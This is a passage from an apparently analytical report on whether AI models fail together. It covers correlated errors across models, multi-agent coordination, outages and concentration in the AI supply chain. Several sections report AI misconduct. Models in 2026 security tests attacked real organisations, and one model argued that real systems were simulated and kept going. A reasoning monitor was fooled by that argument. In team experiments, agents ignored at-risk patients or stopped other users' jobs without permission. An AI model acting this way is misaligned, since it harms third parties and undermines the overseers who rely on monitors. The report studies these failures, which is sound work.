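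Of the three industries, software is the most like AI in how failures spread. A meltdown at one nuclear plant does not damage the reactor at the next, and regulators usually have days or weeks to deal with a failing bank, but identical software can fail everywhere within an hour. However, the owners of the computers that crashed in July 2024 noticed immediately, whereas a shared AI model could go on giving plausible but harmful answers for months. The best way to judge its dangers may therefore be to check whether different models make the same mistakes.

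## Experiments on whether AI models fail together

A customer who adds a second AI supplier hopes that the second will be right when the first is wrong. Researchers can check this easily by putting the same questions to hundreds of models and comparing their mistakes. A large experiment in the 1980s tested the similar hope behind N-version programming and found it partly mistaken.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

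*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Airbus already used two such programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more inputs and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

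Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the assumption of independence. The programmers had also given similar answers about which parts of the task were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory that some inputs are hard for everyone.

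Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults behind the joint failures and concluded that minor differences in how and where programmers work would do little to prevent such failures.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students, using five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first tests. At least two of those 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115 if the programs had failed independently. Many of the shared faults came from hard or ambiguous passages in the specification.

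Redundancy still helped. The researchers formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority vote of each group as its answer. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a group of three on 131. If failures had been independent, the group average would have been below one. About two-thirds of the groups never failed, so the remaining third failed on about 416 inputs each, slightly more than the average single program. A majority vote cannot correct a fault that two of the three programs share. A bank that bought three AI models could be in either position, and would have to compare the models' mistakes to find out which.

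### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made the largest comparison of this kind. Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so counting all their agreements would make them look more alike than they are. Kim and colleagues therefore took only the questions that both models got wrong, and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards:

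| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer if models chose at random | Same wrong answer in practice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |

For a third dataset, 20 models rated how well the résumé matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs. The researchers rated 450 pairs by hand and counted any difference between a model's rating and theirs as an error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly.

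Kim and colleagues then examined why some pairs of models shared more wrong answers than others. Models from the same developer agreed on more wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for developer. On HELM, agreement on wrong answers was 2 percentage points higher if two models shared a developer, and more than 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer made the larger difference, about 7 points compared with about 5 for accuracy. The results on both leaderboards suggest that rival developers' models become more alike in their mistakes as they improve.

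Models from different companies can also fail together. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on HELM, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A customer who bought both as a safeguard against errors would have gained almost no extra protection.

Choosing at random is a weak baseline, however, because many multiple-choice questions have one plausible wrong answer, and a model that can rule out the implausible ones will often choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and Jo's work on baselines suggests that it could account for much of the apparent monoculture. Whatever the cause, a second model that gives the same wrong answers as the first won't catch those mistakes.

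A hiring simulation in the same paper better shows how much independence several models provide. Twenty firms used AI models to rank applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. When all the firms used the same model, 75% of applicants got no interview. When each firm picked one of 20 models at random, this fell to about 20%. If the models' rankings had been unrelated, it would have been 0.3%. Using different models therefore provided much of the possible independence, but far from all of it. Some applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so part of the 20% may reflect good judgement rather than shared error.

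### What another frontier developer adds

In most measurements, the errors of frontier models from different companies are strongly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. Some of that correlation would appear among any sensible forecasters, because they are all wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The human figures also come from different questions, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks.

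*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. Frontier models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. A customer who wants models that fail independently might therefore gain more from an open-weight model than from another developer's frontier model, though the open-weight judges were also less accurate. The pattern did not hold on a second set of questions, about safety, where Gemini models' errors were hardly more correlated than those of open-weight models.

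A standard formula gives a sense of what such numbers mean. If N models are equally accurate and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates is as good as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many models there are.

| Correlation between errors | Three models are worth | Ten models are worth | Upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
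| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and the correlation between different models' errors was 0.59. Thirty estimates from different models were therefore equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not distinguishably more alike between models from the same family than between other models.

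A stronger correlation does not have to mean more joint failures, because accuracy matters too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true, and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. If each model accepts a proportion p of false claims, both accept

p² + ρp(1 − p)

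of them. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, the correlation also fell, yet the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why model families matter so little here. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they will both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. If better training halves each model's error rate to 10% but raises the correlation to 0.6, that figure falls to 6.4%. Better models can therefore fail together less often even though their errors overlap more. But the second model becomes a less useful check, catching 36% of the other's mistakes instead of 51%.

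Overlap like this is dangerous if people take agreement as proof. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, put hard science questions to the older model GPT-4.1 up to 50 times each. Among the questions where it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong for 48%. In a smaller exploratory check, GPT models and two of three Claude models shared confident wrong answers more often than expected by chance. A hospital that accepted a diagnosis because two companies' models agreed could be relying on an error that both models share.

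### Questions that defeat every model

Most of these studies compare models in pairs, but a threshold catastrophe would need many models to fail at once, and the same pairwise results can occur whether or not they do. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong, and every pair shares exactly one mistake. The shared mistakes could fall on three different questions, so that at least one model answers each question correctly. Or they could all fall on the same question, which all three models would then get wrong.

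*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and counted how often they all failed on the same problem. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. The best single model solved 83.6% of the problems, and a customer who always knew which model to trust would have solved 94.8%. A smaller group of 18 models all failed on the same five of 63 hard programming problems.

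Models were more likely to all fail on the same question when they had no answers to choose from. When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. Chen then removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, and every model failed on the same ten. With four options and dozens of models, at least one will usually guess correctly. Few real tasks offer a list of answers, so the multiple-choice leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used may hide the failures that matter most for a fragmented sector.

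These results rest on few cases, and the plausible range for the mathematics figure is 3.0% to 8.1%. A mistake in the official answers would also look like a failure by every model. A panel of five AI judges marked the science questions without answer options, and those judges may have had blind spots of their own. Still, the beta-factor model would predict this kind of floor if some causes of failure affected every provider. Going from 21 providers to 40 would probably do little to lower it.

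### Traders with the same blind spots

Shared mistakes become more serious when models act on one another's results. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* studied this in two steps. In the first, seven models each decided how much of an asset to buy or sell in 64 situations, which varied in price, trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. The researchers removed the part of each decision that the gap between the asset's price and its true value could explain, then measured how similar the rest was between each of the 21 pairs of models.

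Pairs of more capable models were more alike (p ≤ 0.001, depending on the measure of capability), while sharing a provider made no significant difference (p ≥ 0.28). These results underlie the finding that two strong models from different companies resembled each other more than two weak ones from the same company. Combining any number of the models could remove only about half of the variance in this unexplained behaviour.

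The evidence about companies is weaker than these figures make it appear. Every model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could affect the result substantially. Only a few pairs shared a provider, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The behaviour the models shared was also not always a mistake. For example, two traders may both be right to hold back when prices are volatile.

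In the second step, models traded for 100 rounds alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. As models replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely, so their similarity did no harm. The researchers then told every model, in a stream of commentary, that the official estimate of the value was 25–30% too high. In a market made up entirely of models, pricing errors grew to between five and seven times those of the random traders.

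Each of these markets contained only one AI model, so the experiment did not test whether a mix of models would have done better. The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the models may simply have followed it. But models from different developers would all receive such commentary.

Two other experiments suggest that varying the information can help even if the models are identical. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents running on one model responded identically to a forecast about other drivers and crowded onto the same road. Their journeys averaged about 96 minutes, compared with 61, 62 and 71 minutes for groups of the same size that mixed people with 5, 10 and 15 agents. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents had to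 divide their requests between two services. They wasted less capacity when each received a different random number than when all received the same one. A single provider could therefore prevent some kinds of crowding cheaply, though random numbers would not help with a false belief that every copy of the model holds.

### Common teachers and common foundations

Developers can also pass weaknesses to one another through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) trained every model in a group of open models on outputs from the same teacher, and measured how many different attacks it took to get past the safeguards of the whole group. For a group of eight models from five providers, that number fell by about a quarter after training on the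 outputs of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. For a less varied group of six, it fell by only about 6% at that stage, but by much more after a second round with Claude Opus as the teacher.

Testing the models one at a time would have missed most of the change. In a group of ten small models, individual resistance to attack fell by about 5%, while the number of attacks needed to defeat most of the group fell by 15%. Some of this loss may come from the additional training itself, which can weaken a model's safeguards whatever the source of the data. The attacks were also deliberate, so the results are only indirect evidence about accidents. But if smaller developers depend on the same few teacher models, the sector could become less varied even as the number of companies grows.

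*Picking on the Same Person*, an early paper by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022), reported less worrying results when it tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, but sharing a foundation model had mixed effects that depended largely on how developers adapted it. Those models were far weaker than today's, and developers changed them more for each task. Many current products use a provider's model without retraining it, which leaves less room for adaptation to make outcomes differ.

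### Dividing the work among agents

Several agents can fail together even without a gap in their knowledge, because each leaves a problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one AI agent with a team of nine running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not meet both targets, so the agents had to prioritize either safety or cost.

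A manager agent divided the work among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models tested, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the weakest two. Good results on this task did not predict good results on a second one, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17.

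Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which resembles the shirking that Sagan described among guards. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, and when they noticed patients at risk, they more often ignored the problem or left it to someone else. Differences in testing, noticing and attempted repairs statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. However, another AI model classified this behaviour from the transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its classifications. In the news task, the same explanation held consistently for only one model.

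The best remedy was a written safety specification together with one agent authorized to repair any part of the program. Having the agents review one another's work or use a group chat did not reliably help. The experiment used only Claude models, so the remedy may not work as well with other models.

In Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, the agents served different users with competing requests. The experiments covered 77 scenarios in four settings, including researchers who share a computing budget, patients who need urgent appointments at a full clinic, and programmers who want their repairs in the next software release. A single agent acting for everyone usually did better than a group with one agent per user, even when the agents could exchange messages. The figures show how much of the best possible result each arrangement achieved, or for the clinic, the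 share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without anyone else losing theirs for good:

| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |
| Software release | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
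| Software release | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |

Larger groups behaved worse in the budget task. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message one another (81%) than when they could (70%), because they still shared the calendar and the patients' notes.

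With common rules, groups of agents could do better than a single agent. When every agent in the clinic received the same instructions about urgent patients, success rose to 95% with Opus 5 and 92% with Sonnet 5, well above the single agent's results. In the software task, groups that knew the order of priorities and had a leader reached 97% with both models. These groups resemble the airlines in Perrow's account, which stay separate but obey the same air traffic control.

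Neither experiment shows that fewer developers would be safer. Even if one company supplied every model, a patient and a clinic could have separate agents with different instructions, and agents from several companies could follow one set of rules. A sole developer might introduce such rules more easily, because it could train all its models to follow them. But Paliskara and colleagues measured how well the groups performed. They did not test what would happen if the single coordinating agent had a serious flaw, such as a misunderstanding of the clinic's rules that could make it fail every patient at once.

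### From test questions to rare disasters

Benchmarks work well for mistakes that models make often, but much less well for failures that would happen once in years of use. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot show that aircraft software meets the extremely low failure rates it needs, or that separate programs fail independently at such rates.

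Confirming that two models fail independently soon takes an unmanageable number of tests as failures become rarer. If each model failed on one input in 10,000, independent failures would coincide once in 100 million inputs. To be 95% sure that joint failures were no more common than that, a tester would need to run about 300 million inputs without seeing one. Knight and Leveson could disprove independence with a million tests because joint failures were fairly common, but a million tests without a joint failure would not have been enough to confirm it.

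Putting a correlation of 0.4 into the beta-factor model would not reliably estimate the risk that most providers fail together. A disaster might begin with a bad update, a stolen password or an agent with access to the wrong database, and a test of knowledge about chemistry, for example, measures none of these. Providers' serious failures could be less correlated than this if each has its own engineers and procedures, or more correlated if they share a data centre. Shared wrong answers may also do little harm where a person checks them.

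The experiments are more informative about one safeguard, developers' increasing use of one AI model to monitor another. Gorbett and colleagues' results suggest that a monitor's accuracy will usually matter more than which company made it, even though a rival company's model sounds more independent than one from the same laboratory. This applies to weakest-link catastrophes too, because a dangerous model might escape if the monitor meant to catch it makes the same mistake.

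## Records of AI outages, incidents and shared suppliers

Unlike test questions, companies' accounts of their own outages and accidents can show how often a bad update or a power cut stops AI services, at least for small events. The implications for consolidation depend partly on how consolidated the sector already is, and different ways of measuring this give very different answers.

### Counting developers and their shares

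A count of AI developers might come to five or six if the concern is the most capable models, but would run to dozens if it is any model that others can build on. Five developers signed the White House accord in September 2026. Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, studied six that they considered state of the art. Cen and colleagues began their map of the AI supply chain with 36 large model providers, including Midjourney, best known for generating images. Akimitsu cites a dataset of 164 frontier models from 2025 alone, 79 of them from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones.

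Estimates of market share vary just as much. On the routing platform that Akimitsu's figures come from, the largest provider had 19% of use in July 2026 and no other provider reached 16%. Pirrone and colleagues put Anthropic's share of the market at 31.4% in 2025. Neither figure is an official statistic, and they probably describe different customers.

Further up the supply chain there is less room for doubt. Akimitsu's figures, on the index where anything above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated, are:

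| Layer | Leading share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---:|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57% (largest of three firms) | 4,174 |
| AI accelerator chips | 86% (Nvidia) | at least 7,400 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |

Akimitsu gives no index for accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, but an 86% share contributes almost 7,400 by itself.

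Pirrone and colleagues combine such bottlenecks into one index. They assume that a developer needs computing power, data, talent, capital and energy all at once, and give each input a vulnerability V between 0 and 1. The index is 1 minus the product of the five values of (1 − V), each raised to a power that reflects the input's importance. If any V reached 1, the index would be 1, however secure the other inputs were. They calculated an index of 0.82, with energy (0.90) and computing power (0.85) among the main contributors.

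This index measures threats to production rather than accidents. An earthquake in Taiwan, which has 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips, could delay new models for years, since a new factory takes about five years to build. But existing models would keep running on chips that data centres already have. Chip concentration would matter more for accidents if a widely used chip had a hidden flaw, because the same fault could appear at several providers.

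### A map that counts relationships

Cen and colleagues, who published their map in November 2026, also calculate a concentration index, but it measures something different. They collected more than 13,000 public documents, such as news articles and press releases, and used a language model to identify which organisations supplied, funded or worked with one another. When they checked 50 of these relationships by hand, 45 were entirely correct, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were no longer available.

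For the index, they counted each company's relationships in each month and divided by the total to get its share. They then calculated the index as competition authorities do, but on a scale from 0 to 1. The reciprocal of the index is the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same score.

| Part of the supply chain | Companies | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
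|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.054 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.036 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 0.026 | 38 |
| All | 3,677 | 0.020 | 51 |

The index counts relationships and not revenue, so a small company's order for a few chips counts as much as Nvidia's supply of a giant data centre. This is why the hardware figure would be only 540 on the competition authorities' scale, which would suggest a highly competitive market. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration. Their search was in English and started from model providers, so a company that often appears in the technology press may look more important than it is. The ranking is more reliable than the absolute numbers, and it matches Akimitsu's finding that hardware is more concentrated than models.

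The map is less clear about trends. Cen and colleagues report that concentration has risen, and the share of relationships held by the most connected 10% of companies has trended upwards since 2022. But the equivalent number of equal companies has also trended upwards, which suggests that concentration has fallen. Both measures can rise when many small companies join the network, because they enlarge the group at the bottom while the biggest companies' shares shrink.

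Individual links are more useful to a customer than the totals. The map connects Anthropic with Google in 44 of its 48 months, and one entry lists Google Cloud among the clouds through which OpenAI serves its models. Pirrone and colleagues note that Anthropic arranged access to up to a million of Google's AI chips. A bank that bought models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have three suppliers that all depended partly on Google's infrastructure. A fault there would not necessarily stop all three, since OpenAI and Anthropic also use other companies' data centres, but the bank would have less protection than the number of suppliers suggests.

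### Outages at one provider and at several

Most outages seem to begin with ordinary engineering problems. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents at Microsoft and found that the main cause was infrastructure, the machines and networks that the models run on. The time engineers took to control an incident also differed greatly from other cloud services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model settings, the software that runs the models, and day-to-day operations. Such problems usually start inside one company, so rival providers should often fail at different times.

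Xiaoyu Chu and colleagues compared eight public AI services from three providers in a 2025 conference paper, *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models*. ChatGPT failed less often than Anthropic's Claude but took longer to recover. OpenAI was better at keeping a failure in one of its services from affecting the others. If a customer's main and backup products came from the same developer, the protection the backup offered would therefore have depended on which developer it was.

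Rival AI services sometimes fail together. On the morning of 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all had outages. The news site TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two. If so, customers spread the failure by trying to switch services.

On 18 November 2025, a failure at a shared supplier, Cloudflare, prevented many people from reaching ChatGPT or Claude, although nothing was wrong with either model. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large part of the web, had changed the permissions on a database. The change doubled the size of a file used by its bot-detection software, which failed because the file exceeded the size limit. Cloudflare had most traffic flowing again after about three hours. The two companies' market shares and tests of how alike their models were would not have revealed this connection.

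Switching providers during an outage can lose a user's conversation. Pandey and Singh (2026) simulated 750 switches in *ContinuityBench*. Simple switching software kept the service running but almost always lost the conversation so far, so a customer halfway through disputing a bill would have had to start again. Software that passed the history to the new provider preserved it 99.2% of the time. Pandey and Singh work for a company that sells this kind of software, so they have an interest in the result, but the problem itself is plausible.

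The switching software can also fail, and it may do so just when a provider fails. *FailureAtlas* (2026) catalogues faults in programs that connect businesses to several AI providers, mostly from bug reports for one popular program, LiteLLM. Two of the faults start with a failure at a provider. In one, called a retry storm, many programs resend their failed requests at once and overload whatever is still working. In the other, the software miscounts the requests in progress and may refuse new ones although it has room for them. A business therefore cannot assume that its backup will fail independently of its main supplier.

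### Two faulty updates

Users notice an outage, but they may not notice when a model update is faulty. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users at the time, and the update reached them within about two days.

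The new model had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and a small group of trial users had liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no test specifically for flattery, released it anyway. Complaints spread over the weekend. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the previous version, which took about another day. Businesses that had pinned an older version through the API kept the old behaviour.

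This was tight coupling in both directions, because one company could spread a fault to hundreds of millions of people in days and remove it almost as fast. If ten developers had split the users equally, a similar mistake by one of them would have reached a tenth as many people. But any developer that trained its model on users' approval could have made the same mistake, and smaller developers might have taken longer to notice it.

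Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025 developed more slowly and were more confusing. Three separate faults made Claude's answers worse. The first, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different version. It affected under 1% of requests at first, but a routine change to how the company distributed traffic raised that to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

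Anthropic's tests missed the faults users reported, partly because Claude often recovered from a single mistake. The company runs its models on three kinds of chip, and the faults looked different on each, so the complaints did not point to one cause. But the variety in hardware also limited the damage. Among customers who used the same model through Amazon's cloud, the routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of requests, and through Google's it affected almost none. A customer who bought the model through two clouds would therefore have had more protection in this case than a count of developers suggests.

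It is hard to tell how many customers left after either episode. Some programmers said publicly that they had moved from Claude to OpenAI's rival coding tool. But ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, so the flattering update did not drive people away in large numbers. If customers rarely leave after a visible fault, competition will do little to punish developers for hidden ones.

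### One testing firm, four developers

Several AI accidents in 2026 happened during security tests in which a model plays an attacker and tries to find hidden information on a simulated network. Developers switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking to see what the model could do without them. After OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, other cases emerged in which models had entered real organisations' systems. By late September, four developers had each acknowledged at least one such case.

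Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all involved Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States that tests models for leading developers. The companies' statements make it possible to separate the incidents that shared this supplier from those that did not:

| Developer | Who ran the test | What the models reached | Irregular's environment? |
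|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face | No |
| OpenAI | Irregular | A real website | Yes |
| Anthropic | Irregular | Outside organisations, in four incidents | Yes |
| Meta | Irregular | One company | Yes |
| Google | Irregular | Three companies | Yes |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Real online accounts and services | No |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) named Irregular in July, and Anthropic later said the same partner had built the test behind a fourth incident. OpenAI (2026) attributed one of its cases to Irregular and said Irregular had told it of related incidents at other laboratories. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular, and Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic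 had disclosed. The evidence for Google is a newspaper report that named Irregular. Google confirmed the report's details, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026).

In Irregular's tests, the developers believed that the simulated network was closed, and OpenAI and Anthropic had told their models so, but it was connected to the internet. One exercise also used an invented company whose name happened to match a real website. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both attacked a real target because of a coincidental name match like this, apparently in the same exercise. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, because one mistake in one firm's test environment affected four competing developers.

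Two of the cases had other causes. The UK institute had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools, but had not told them exactly how they could use it. It counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another laboratory's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 was involved. In one event, OpenAI's model used an access credential that the other laboratory's agent had left in public view. Testing either model alone would have missed this interaction between two developers' models.

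The incidents in the table have three causes: a fault at OpenAI, a fault at Irregular and an unclear rule at the UK institute. A reader who counts rows instead of causes might conclude that AI developers kept making the same kind of mistake independently. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise treats Anthropic's incidents as a problem in the supply chain for tests, not as four independent model failures.

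That is only part of the explanation, because the models behaved differently once they were online. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 kept finding reasons to believe that real systems were simulated. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its mistake. Google says Gemini also stopped in all three of its cases, according to a press report that Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog.

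Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour. In September, after further study, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. When Anthropic reran the research model from earlier points in its test, the model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. The shared fault created the opportunity, but each model's behaviour affected how much harm followed.

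The fault was not entirely Irregular's. Anthropic cited a misunderstanding between the two companies and said that either could have checked the connection beforehand or watched the tests more closely. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter as saying that the internet access was meant to make the tests realistic, but that the companies had not fully coordinated. Leveson and colleagues would recognise this kind of accident, in which separate organisations make sensible decisions that are dangerous together.

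### Few testers for many developers

Having several developers gave no protection against this fault, because there were so few testers. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026), citing CNBC, describes Irregular as one of the few organisations able to run advanced tests of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would continue to work with it. One mistake could have affected even more developers if the sector had twenty of them and the same few testers. In a sector with a single developer, that developer's models could still have reached the internet through Irregular.

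Using more testers would not clearly have helped either. A model under test has to stay contained everywhere, so each additional test environment is another place where containment might fail. This differs from buying a second AI model as a backup, where either model can keep the service going. Models also went beyond their limits in tests at the UK institute, which were unrelated to Irregular's fault. For this kind of accident, two careful testers are better than ten of mixed quality, though a second tester may still find dangers that the first one missed.

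Concentration did make the problem easier to fix. According to Semafor, Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests and did not plan to restore it until it had a better way to contain them. This one decision protected several developers at once, as a central fix can after a faulty software update. But Irregular could act only after somebody noticed the problem, and the earliest known incident in its environment took place in January 2026, about six months before it cut off access.

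### How one disclosure led to others

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic began the search two days after the disclosure and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet and found three incidents, involving six runs. On 27 July it told Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Irregular notified OpenAI of OpenAI's own case on 29 July, and Google learned of its three cases at the end of the month.

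Within about ten days, one company's embarrassing admission had helped expose a fault that affected three others. United's pilots knew about a hazard that TWA's did not, but this time the warning reached rivals without a merger or any legal duty to report. Anthropic publicly praised OpenAI for publishing and urged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

A single developer could have searched all the records without waiting for a rival's announcement, but it might not have looked. Anthropic had held records of its incidents for months before OpenAI's announcement prompted it to read them. With several developers, it is more likely that at least one will notice a problem, and outsiders can then ask why the others have not reported it.

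The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google decided its cases did not require a public announcement and confirmed them only in September, after a newspaper had written about them. Other developers already knew about the fault at Irregular by then, so the delay probably did them little harm. It could have done much more if Google had been the first to discover the problem.

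Even a company that wants to find its own accidents can overlook some. Anthropic's first review, which used an AI agent to search the records, missed a group of tests that also had internet access. The company found the January incident in August, while preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that is investigating the incidents. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. Claude examined the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged and found no further cases of similar severity.

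Anthropic also tested newer monitoring systems on the old incidents. One that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The monitor and the model thus made the same mistake, as one would expect from the experiments on correlated errors.

### How much models differ

The earlier probability calculations gave every provider the same 2% failure rate. But a model's maker is only a rough guide to how it will behave, because models from the same company can differ greatly. After the incidents, Anthropic built a faulty security test whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and tried it on several of its models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

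If developers differ from one another as much as Anthropic's own models do, which developers remain in the market may matter more than how many. If a weakest-link catastrophe were the main concern, removing the most reckless of ten developers could reduce the risk more than merging several careful ones. Even a monopoly would not guarantee that customers used the safer model, since one company can sell both a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one.

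However, these rates come from one artificial test, and Anthropic is unsure how far they apply to the real world. A model that does badly on the test may still be harmless as a customer-service chatbot, because nobody is telling it to attack anything. The rates also describe particular model versions, which developers replace every few months.

### What incident records leave out

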